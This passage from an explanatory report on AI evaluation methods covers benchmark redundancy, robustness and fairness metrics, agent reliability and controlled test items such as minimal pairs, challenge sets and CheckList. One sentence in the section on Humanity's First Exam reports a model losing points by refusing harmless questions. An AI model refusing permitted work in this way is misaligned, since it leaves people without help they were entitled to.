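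Developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The adjustment lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change is wide, from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%. Release date probably accounts for some of the general factor, but how much can't be determined from these data.

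### What a single scale leaves out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes the one-factor idea to its conclusion and puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It predicts each score as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

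The scale predicts most scores well, and its errors are useful for diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. According to the paper, no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities.

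Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in what remains after removing the general component. That component captured about half of the variance in the data. A second component, barely larger than chance would produce, separated models that were good at acting as agents from those better at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Claude.

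Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. A single underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the difference matters when deciding whether to drop a metric. If the scores correlate only because developers work on every ability, the correlation could break as soon as one developer neglects an area. Epoch AI acknowledges that the second component is slight evidence for this explanation.

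### Predicting a benchmark from the others

A more direct way to check for redundancy is to hide a benchmark's scores and try to predict them. Zhu did this with four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as handling banking requests. The four did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance, so by that structural test they measured nothing distinct.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, testing each prediction on language models left out of the fitting. A version that used only a language model's average score on the eleven benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores. A version with three factors explained 80.8%, and the mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement also appeared with two, four or five factors.

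These results came from ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small. A similar linear method gave almost the same improvement. But with methods based on decision trees, using three factors instead of one average raised the mean squared error, by 0.23 for a random forest and 0.18 for gradient boosting. Tree methods can capture more complicated relationships, but 96 configurations is little data for them, and they predicted worse than ridge regression even from the average alone. The linear results should count for more, but they are only modest evidence because the improvement is small and depends on the method.

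Zhu's two tests can give different results because one requires a factor to account for more variance than chance would produce, while the other only requires predictions to get reliably better. But the predictive result doesn't show that the economic benchmarks add information of their own. When one of the four was hidden, the other three stayed among the predictors, and the three-factor version also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better. Zhu notes that a stronger test would hide all four at once.

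### Weaknesses that every model shares

All these methods compare models with one another, so they can miss a fault that every model has. Suppose three models score 40%, 60% and 80% overall, but 10%, 15% and 20% on questions about dates. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, so a factor analysis would treat the date questions as redundant, although all three models get at least 80% of them wrong. The first step of the analysis subtracts each metric's average score, which removes the evidence that scores on date questions are low.

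For example, in HELM, Liang and colleagues measured how well models predicted tweets in African American English and in White English, using bits per byte, where lower is better. Every model scored above 2.0 on the African American English tweets, while almost every model scored below 1.9 on the White English tweets. OPT, the best model on this test, scored 2.114 on the former and 1.506 on the latter. Some of the gap could exist because the African American English tweets are harder for any reader to predict, but a correlation between the two sets of scores would not show the gap at all.

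Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. The overall scores correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, so an evaluator checking for redundancy might well have left the tests out. Yet the tests showed that the models generally did worse with images than with text. In one test, which involves finding tokens hidden in boxes without opening boxes needlessly, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only images and 0.989 when it was also given the same information in text. The format made no significant difference to the people who took that test.

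A correlation can also stay high when one model has a serious fault. If 30 models have accuracies from 30% to 88%, in steps of two points, and each keeps 90% of its correct answers when the text changes, accuracy and robustness correlate perfectly. If the robust accuracy of the model at 72% then falls from 64.8% to 38.8%, a collapse much like TNLG v2's, the correlation is still 0.96.

### Deciding whether to keep a metric

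Zhu proposes that anyone introducing a benchmark should run both of the tests above, after adjusting for release date, and publish the results. That is a sensible way to find out whether a new column would change how people compare models. For diagnosis, an evaluator also needs to look at individual models and at the level of the scores:

1. Remove whatever part of the metric is accuracy under another name. For HELM's robustness score, this means using b in place of R.
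2. Repeat the test on the same models. If a model's score changes as much between runs as it differs from other models' scores, the metric is mostly noise at its current size.
3. Predict the metric from the existing ones, using models of similar age and testing the prediction on models left out of the fitting. See whether the errors are larger than the variation between runs.
4. Find the models with the largest errors and test them again. One large error that reappears is a reason to keep the metric, however high the overall correlation.
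5. Compare the scores with a standard set in advance, or with the same models' scores on other item groups. This is the step that can catch a weakness shared by every model.

If a metric adds nothing at step 3, an evaluator who only wants a ranking can drop it, but one who wants a diagnosis should drop it only if steps 4 and 5 also reveal nothing.

By this test, HELM's robustness and fairness scores were poor additions to a ranking but worth keeping for diagnosis, in the form of b. Calibration was worth keeping for both purposes wherever models supplied probabilities. The case for measuring toxicity on the core scenarios was weaker, because most models scored close to zero, leaving little to predict or explain. A small sample would have been enough to check that the rates stayed low.

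The same compromise works for most metrics that fail the test. Running a few hundred items on each new model takes far fewer resources than running the full set, and the evaluator may still notice if a model doesn't fit the old pattern.

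## Defining robustness, fairness and efficiency metrics so that they locate a fault

HELM's robustness score can be rewritten as b, the share of correct answers that become wrong when the input is altered. This separates a model's fragility from its accuracy, but a developer still can't tell from b which alteration caused the errors, or whether the answers would have changed anyway. Fairness and efficiency scores leave similar gaps. In each case, the more useful definition keeps a comparison that the usual one loses by averaging.

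### Robustness: which answers change, and in which direction

An alteration can also turn wrong answers right. If A is a model's accuracy on the original items and g is the share of its wrong answers that the alteration repairs, its accuracy on the altered items is

A′ = A × (1 − b) + (1 − A) × g

Breaks and repairs partly cancel in A′. Suppose model F answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The evaluator asks every question again unchanged, then once with each of three alterations.

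| Second version | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | New accuracy | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 16 | 16 | 80.0% | 2.0% |
| Lower case | 20 | 18 | 79.8% | 2.5% |
| Extra spaces | 24 | 14 | 79.0% | 3.0% |
| Misspellings | 120 | 70 | 75.0% | 15.0% |

Misspellings lower accuracy by only five points, but they break 15% of the correct answers. The unchanged repeat shows how many answers would have broken by chance, so the 2.5% for lower case is barely worth investigating. HELM's worst-case score counts a question as correct only if the model answers the original and every altered version correctly. That score would be 63.6% if no question broke under two alterations. It could be used to rank model F against other models, but it wouldn't show the developer that misspellings caused almost three quarters of the loss.

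The same cancelling occurs in real models. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that makes harmless edits to questions. One edit, involving easily confused words, changed about fifty of each model's answers but hardly changed any model's accuracy. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording the options in English multiple-choice questions turned 149 right answers wrong and 102 wrong answers right, for a net loss of only 1.9 points.

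Some researchers report a single flip rate, the share of answers that change at all. This includes switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of alteration changed about 19.5% of the answers from both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 6 points and GPT's by 8. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, as b and g do.

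Flip rates also depend on how many paraphrases the evaluator tries. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of models that interpret medical images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the model's yes-or-no answer. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, 23% of questions would flip with five paraphrases and 40% with ten. Such rates are comparable only if the evaluators used the same number of paraphrases.

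### Repeated attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combine repeats with rewordings. Their test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with different details. Each model answers each question six times. If c of those answers are right, the chance that four of the six, picked at random, are all right is

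pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. The result is 100% for six right answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family score, which is the chance of getting 16 right answers out of 16.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but their average family score was 86%. Small differences between models grew under the stricter family score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family score.

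Requiring all 16 answers to be right inevitably lowers the score. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time, so it would have scored about 59% if its errors had fallen at random. It scored 85.8%, which means that its errors clustered on particular questions.

The family score is still mainly a ranking metric. Two models could each get 18 of 24 answers right in one family of four questions. If one model always fails the same question and no others, it scores zero. If the other gets five, five, four and four answers right on the four questions, it scores 0.05%. These scores are almost identical, but the raw counts distinguish the first model's fixed fault from the second's erratic failures. Averaged over 18 models, about half the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

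The families also help narrow down the cause of a failure. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failures had them on just one question, and different models often failed the same question. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant of a spatial puzzle. That variant had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions in the family had only 11 in total. A developer could compare the difficult variant with the other three, which are nearly identical, to see what had changed.

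Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Since 58% of the questions included images, vision would account for many errors even if it were no harder than text. The scores are stronger evidence that images are harder for the models, because the top nine had family scores of 83% to 97% on text alone but 64% to 89% on questions with images. Opus 5.5 also lost 4.4 points by refusing to answer harmless questions, which needs a different fix.

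The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the 86% isn't an estimate of reliability in everyday use. The description "easy for people" also needs some qualification, because individual human testers got 90.8% of the sampled questions right, less than the best models scored on a single try, and nobody measured how consistent people were.

### Fairness: changed wording and gaps between groups

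HELM's fairness tests either change the wording of a question or compare accuracy between groups. Changing only the wording makes the cause of a difference in accuracy clearer, but the test covers only the changes that an evaluator thought to make. The cause of a gap between groups is harder to identify, because any difference between their texts can contribute to it.

The gap in HELM between OPT's results on African American English and White English tweets could reflect topic as well as dialect, because the two sets contained different tweets.

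In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used grammar rules to rewrite benchmark questions in six English dialects. When MMLU questions were in African American English, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 2.3 points and it lost 7.7% of its correct answers. Gemma 2B's accuracy rose by 0.1 points, yet it lost 15.6% of its correct answers. Gemma got only 34.1% of the original questions right, and guessing would get about 25% right, so many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The share of correct answers lost is most informative for models that score well above chance.

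The results also show why evaluators should compare each altered question with its own original. GPT-4o-mini lost 4.8% of its correct answers in Chicano English, which can lower accuracy by at most 4.8 points, but the reported fall is 6.1 points. That figure compares accuracy on the 6,772 questions the rules altered with accuracy on a larger set of 11,672 originals. The altered questions must therefore have been harder than average even in their original wording.

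Pan and colleagues then applied the grammar rules one at a time. Three rules each accounted for at least 45% of the loss by itself on the questions where it applied: using "it" where standard English has "there", dropping "is" (as in "she always studying"), and using "y'all". A developer can therefore work on a few specific constructions rather than on African American English as a whole.

Such rules only approximate how people write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from 17,479 real tweets and uses a model to translate them into Standard American English and back. If the tested model labels a tweet negative and its translation neutral, either the model is sensitive to dialect or the translation changed the meaning. The paper's stricter measure counts a tweet only if its label is the same after the round trip and native speakers found the back-translation natural.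 With this measure, Gemma-3's agreement between the dialects rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so bad translation probably explains little of the disagreement.

A test that only adds misspellings to prompts would miss much of the disadvantage that non-native English speakers face. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 models prompts that varied separately in spelling, grammar, vocabulary, organisation and content. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their responses, but weak vocabulary, organisation and content in the prompts led to the same weaknesses in the responses.

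The basic way to locate gaps between groups is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results for each group separately. The best-known example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, while no program exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Solon Barocas and colleagues later described the choices involved in such an evaluation, including which groups to compare and on what data.

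A model's overall score depends on how evaluators combine results from different groups. Suppose a model answers 800 English questions with 90% accuracy, 150 Spanish questions with 84% and 50 Yorùbá questions with 50%. Its accuracy over all questions is 87.1%, and its average over the three languages is 74.7%. An evaluator who saw only these two numbers would not know that the model gets half the Yorùbá questions wrong. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no way of averaging is right for every purpose, and that evaluators should interpret overall and group results together.

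Reporting only the worst group's score can also mislead, because the worst group can change. If an update raises Yorùbá from 50% to 75% but lowers Spanish from 84% to 60%, the lowest score rises by 10 points. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found a real case in which a change in the lowest-scoring group hid an improvement in Amharic. It recommends also reporting the gain for whichever group was worst at the start.

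A low score in Yorùbá could mean that the model reads the language badly, writes it badly or doesn't know the facts. *NaijaFacts* (2026) separates these possibilities by varying the country each question is about and the language it is asked in. Failing questions about Nigeria even in English suggests that the model doesn't know the facts, while failing questions about every country in Yorùbá suggests that it has trouble with the language. *NaijaFacts* also has the model answer Yorùbá questions in English. A higher score in that condition suggests that the model understood the questions but couldn't express the answers in Yorùbá.

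Comparing a model's scores with those of other models also helps locate a fault. *DEPART* (2026) found that models scored lowest in much the same languages, and that average scores were nearly twice as high in the languages with the most text on the web as in those with little. If a model's gap in Yorùbá is typical, that suggests a shortage of text that affects the whole field, but an unusually large gap may come from a fault in the model itself.

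### Efficiency: what the extra cost buys

Cost means little without accuracy, because a program that returned a blank answer to every question would be the fastest and cheapest in any comparison. One way to consider both is to list models from cheapest to most expensive and keep each one only if it is more accurate than every cheaper model. The remaining models form the accuracy-cost frontier. For any model off the frontier, another model is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

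The table does this for Google's Gemini 4 models, using the family scores from Kelly and colleagues. Cost here means the average number of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model produces while reasoning.

| Model and reasoning effort | Thinking tokens | Family score | On the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argon, low | 0 | 56.7% | Yes |
| Carbon, low | 29 | 63.1% | Yes |
| Hydrogen, low | 601 | 70.2% | Yes |
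| Neon, low | 787 | 86.8% | Yes |
| Argon, high | 1,838 | 76.6% | No |
| Carbon, high | 6,616 | 80.5% | No |
| Neon, extra high | 9,852 | 85.8% | No |
| Hydrogen, extra high | 13,775 | 68.9% | No |

Neon used more than 12 times as many tokens at extra high effort without any measurable benefit, since the one-point difference is well within sampling error. A frontier based on price might look different, because companies charge more per token for some models than for others. Token counts from different companies aren't comparable, so the table covers only one company.

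The frontier helps an evaluator choose between models. To find waste within one model, the evaluator can compare that model's effort settings on each group of items. When Carbon went from low to high effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision, where the extra tokens were nearly useless. The small gain on vision is further evidence that the visual errors come from poor perception, which longer reasoning does little to correct.

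Response times can be split up too. Liang and colleagues model the time a request takes as

time = F(p) + s × n

where F(p) is the time needed to read a prompt of p tokens, s is the time per output token and n is the number of output tokens. Suppose two models each read a prompt in 2 seconds and finish in 12. One writes 100 tokens at 0.1 seconds each, and the other writes 1,000 at 0.01 seconds each. The first needs faster hardware or software, while the second may just need to write less.

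Cost is especially informative for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, spending $1 on each of 60 successes and $9 on each of 40 failures. The average cost of $4.20 per task doesn't show how much was spent on failures. Dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives $7 per success, of which $6 was spent on failures. The obvious fix is to make the agent give up sooner.

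An agent's spending can also vary widely between runs of the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by running each task five times and dividing the standard deviation of its cost by the mean. An agent that spends $2 on every run scores 0, while one that spends $1 on four runs and $6 on the fifth has the same average but scores 1. The researchers found large swings in spending, especially on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that often require web browsing. Gemini models and many Claude models also took many more actions on the hardest tasks. The measure covers only successful runs, so an evaluator would have to examine spending on failed runs separately.

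### Splitting up the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues measure 12 properties, including erratic spending, and sort them into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and spending stay the same when the agent repeats a task |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, changes in data format and reworded instructions |
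| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The metric for consistent outcomes provides information that accuracy does not. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks has an average consistency of 1, while one with a 60% chance of success on every task averages about 0.04 over many runs. Both are 60% accurate, but only the first has a fixed set of failed tasks to investigate.

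The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The separate metrics showed that most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. A developer would therefore do better to work on how an agent interprets requests and plans its steps than on how it recovers from errors.

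Splitting the metric also helps with predictability. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their success rate. On GAIA, however, their confidence scores became no better at distinguishing the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user decide which answers to check.

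Here, adding metrics sharpens the diagnosis because most of them isolate one condition or one aspect of behaviour. The overall reliability score loses some of that detail by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because averaging would hide rare but severe failures.

Their robustness metrics have the cancelling problem described earlier, because each one divides accuracy under altered conditions by ordinary accuracy. Model F would score 0.94 with misspellings, even though the misspellings made 15% of its correct answers wrong. Calculating b from the same runs would fix this.

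Faulty test items can also look like faults in the agent. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis uses only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration scores in particular, because agents no longer seemed overconfident when they were right and the answer key was wrong. But 26 tasks are few for comparing 15 models. The study also ran each benchmark with only one set of agent software, so the findings may not hold for agents built differently.

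### Extra runs and annotation

Most of these definitions require several times as many runs. Kelly and colleagues needed 3,264 answers from each model to score 544 questions. The agent tests used five ordinary runs and five paraphrases per task. Adding one run with tool failures and one with changed formats brings the total to at least 12 runs per task, compared with one in a typical benchmark.

People's time can be an even greater constraint. To build *Humanity's First Exam*, the researchers collected 1,260 answers from human testers and discarded 179 of 315 question families because people found them too hard or reviewers found flaws. The study of African American English needed three native speakers to check 2,000 examples. Group comparisons require someone to label the groups, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) points out that the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially.

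Testing in stages saves runs. Trying ten alterations separately on 1,000 items takes 10,000 runs, while applying all ten at once takes 1,000. If the combined test breaks 200 correct answers, the evaluator can rerun those 200 items unaltered to remove the ones that broke by chance, then try each alteration separately on the rest. This takes at most 2,200 more runs. Items that fail only when the alterations are combined need a further test with pairs of alterations.

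## Writing test items that isolate one kind of failure

Adding typos to every question in a benchmark isolates the effect of typos, because everything else about the questions stays the same. Most suspected faults are harder to isolate. If a model does badly on questions about dates, an evaluator can't take the dates out and ask the same questions again. The evaluator has to write new items, and these help with diagnosis only if the suspected fault would change the model's answers to them.

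### From a suspected fault to a controlled test

The evaluator first has to state the ability precisely. "Understands dates" is too broad to test, but "can tell which of two dates is later" is specific enough. Benchmark builders often neglect this step. Bean and colleagues audited 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. About half the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and about a third compared their results with a human baseline.

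The next step is to list the shortcuts that would also produce right answers. Suppose the item is "Which is later, 3 March 2021 or 9 June 2022?" A model could get it right by picking the larger day number, the later month or the date that comes second. To test the first shortcut, the evaluator swaps only the day numbers, which gives "Which is later, 9 March 2021 or 3 June 2022?" The June date is still the right answer, but a model that picks the larger day number would now choose the March date.

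Before running the test, the evaluator writes down what each explanation predicts.

| How the model answers | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compares the dates correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks the larger day number | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The overall score can't distinguish the second model from the third. The two separate scores can, and they also give an estimate for a model that uses the shortcut only sometimes. Let s be the share of items on which it uses the shortcut, and a its accuracy on the rest. Then

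accuracy when the shortcut works = s + (1 − s) × a

accuracy when the shortcut fails = (1 − s) × a

The difference between them is s. A model that scores 95% and 60% is probably using the shortcut on about 35% of items. This calculation assumes that a is the same for both kinds of item, so the evaluator has to keep everything else fixed.

Items may also require other skills, such as writing a date in a particular format, which Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately.

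### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 generated pairs, each set covering one contrast in English grammar. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Language models assign a probability to any text, so the evaluator can run this test without asking the model a question.

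A sentence's probability also depends on its length and how common its words are. The two sentences in each pair therefore have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. To check the items, 20 people judged five pairs from each set, and the majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-2, the best of the four models the researchers tested, preferred the grammatical sentence in 81.5% of pairs. It scored 99.6% on matching words like "themselves" to the right noun, but only 70.6% on the rules that forbid questions such as "Which is John fixing bikes?" GPT-2 is long obsolete, but its results show how minimal pairs can replace a vague claim about a model's grammar with separate scores for different kinds of rules.

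A broad suite can include such narrow tests. For example, Liang and colleagues used BLiMP as one of HELM's targeted evaluations. However, BLiMP's method requires access to a model's probabilities, which many providers no longer supply.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of items on which a particular shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built one called HANS for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and 261 contradicted it, so a model that learned it would have been right on 89% of them.

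One item in HANS pairs "The actor was paid by the judge" with "The actor paid the judge". The second sentence doesn't follow, although all its words appear in the first. HANS uses nouns and verbs that make every sentence plausible, because otherwise a model could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" without considering the word order of the first sentence.

HANS also contains items on which the shortcut works. Without them, a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score. The four models tested were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but in most cases scored below 10% when it failed. By the formula above, they were using the shortcut, or something very like it, on around 90% of items. Members of the public also found the items fairly hard, but they scored about the same on both kinds (75% and 77%), so the shortcut doesn't explain their errors.

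### Contrast sets

HELM's film-review test used contrast sets, in which small edits change the right answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and experts wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. In one dataset, a program had to work out the grammar of sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with local US commanders" describes the talks. An expert changed that phrase to "with great urgency", which describes the demanding instead.

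The program, which had scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark, got 64.7% of these phrases right in the original sentences and 46.0% in the edited ones, but it got both versions right only 17.3% of the time. If its errors on the two versions had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 30% (0.647 × 0.460), so the program must have tended to give the same answer to both versions regardless of the final phrase.

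A low score for getting every version of an item right isn't always informative, so for any contrast set it is worth comparing that score with the one unrelated errors would produce. On film reviews, a model got 93.8% of the originals right, 84.2% of the edited versions, and both versions 77.8% of the time. If its errors on the two had been unrelated, it would have got both right 79.0% of the time, so the joint score added almost nothing to the other two.

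Edited items can also be harder than the originals. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the datasets, excluding whoever had written the items. Their scores hardly changed on film reviews, but fell by 6.8 points on questions about whom a passage refers to. The model's score on those questions fell by 15.1 points, probably partly because the edited questions were harder. Most edits took one to three minutes, so editing 1,000 items would take an expert roughly 17 to 50 hours.

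### CheckList's three kinds of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed an approach from software engineering, where programmers test each function of a program without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, is a grid with a row for each ability, such as handling negation or names, and a column for each of three kinds of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple items with known answers. For example, "The food is not poor" should count as positive or neutral.
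- An **invariance test** makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its rating more positive.

The last two don't require labels for the original text, so evaluators can run them on large amounts of real writing. The table gives some failure rates from November 2019 for three commercial sentiment analysis services.

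| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negated negative word ("The food is not poor") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Different place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Negative phrase added | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

These results are old, and current models are very different systems, but they still show that a model can score well on a broad category while failing most items of one kind within it. A version of Google's BERT, a research model, was 91.5% accurate on ordinary test sentences that contained a negation. But it failed 74.0% of items like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", in which neutral words separate the negation from the praise. An evaluator who had only grouped existing items under "negation" would have concluded that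 BERT handled negation well.

Changing one feature also exposed a gender stereotype in a reading model. Given a text in which a man was not a doctor but a woman was, the model wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the genders reversed, it did the same with the woman only 3.2% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's service, which had already been through many rounds of testing and repair. In about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown faults. The researchers also gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions.

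| Help given | Tests written | Abilities tested | Faults worth fixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List of abilities and templates | 13.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list, which takes a few minutes to read. Templates let people write far more items per test, but the extra gain in faults found was small for groups of six. The participants themselves judged which faults were worth fixing, but a new person who rated the same faults gave nearly identical results overall.

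### Templated mathematics problems

Templates became a common way to test whether models were solving mathematics problems or recalling them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, replaced their names and numbers with blanks, and filled in the blanks to generate 50 versions of each problem. Models did fairly well with new names but worse with new numbers.

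Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered every model's accuracy, in one case by over 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

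A later analysis, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), weakens the evidence from changed numbers. It re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which partly or fully explained the decline in several cases. Changing the numbers had altered both how familiar the problem was and how hard the arithmetic was. It would help to have the model give its answer as an expression, such as 44 + 58 + 2 × 44, and let the scoring software calculate the result, as Bean and colleagues suggest for GSM8K.

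Newer models do much better on these problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from Anthropic, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. Its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the changed versions, with 18 answers going from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. If recall alone caused the difference, the model would be relying on it for about 1.3% of problems.

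Having the model write a program to solve each problem didn't help, as 31 answers that had been right became wrong. But the difference between methods could be due to chance, and up to nine of the 31 came from a single template. Many versions of one problem are much weaker evidence than the same number of different problems.

Other results from 2025 and 2026 are less uniform. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that models trained on the written reasoning of stronger models still gave very uneven results when the numbers in a simple puzzle changed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition problems in 13 ways, mostly by changing how the text was laid out or encoded. Average accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus. Some open models scored zero on certain alterations.

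All the models did relatively well when only the wording changed, so the large drops probably reflect trouble reading unusual text more than trouble with mathematics. Explaining why Opus stood out would require looking at its answers. A controlled item can establish which change causes a failure without showing what goes wrong inside the model. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) makes the same point about earlier studies of irrelevant clauses.

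### Objections to narrow tests

Narrow tests find only the faults someone thought to look for. Gardner and colleagues accept that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one. For example, the commercial services in the CheckList study correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but this doesn't prove that they treated all groups fairly.

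This objection limits what an evaluator can conclude from a pass, but a failure is still real. Evaluators can also look for more kinds of failure. In the CheckList study, giving people a list of abilities more than doubled the number they tested, and the Microsoft team thought of cases that the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou". Results from a broad suite can also suggest what to test. TNLG v2's collapse on altered stories in HELM, for example, would be a good reason to write narrow tests of spelling and spacing. Automatic searches for groups of items on which a model does poorly can suggest other weaknesses to test.

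Artificial items may also reveal faults that rarely matter in use. Burden warns that a test can be valid in the laboratory and still fail to predict how a system will perform once people rely on it. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) makes a related criticism of BLiMP, finding that its templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged in 2019 that some sentences were implausible, but argued that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. Their argument answers the complaint about plausibility, but the lack of variety remains a problem because a model might handle the template and fail on a more complicated sentence.

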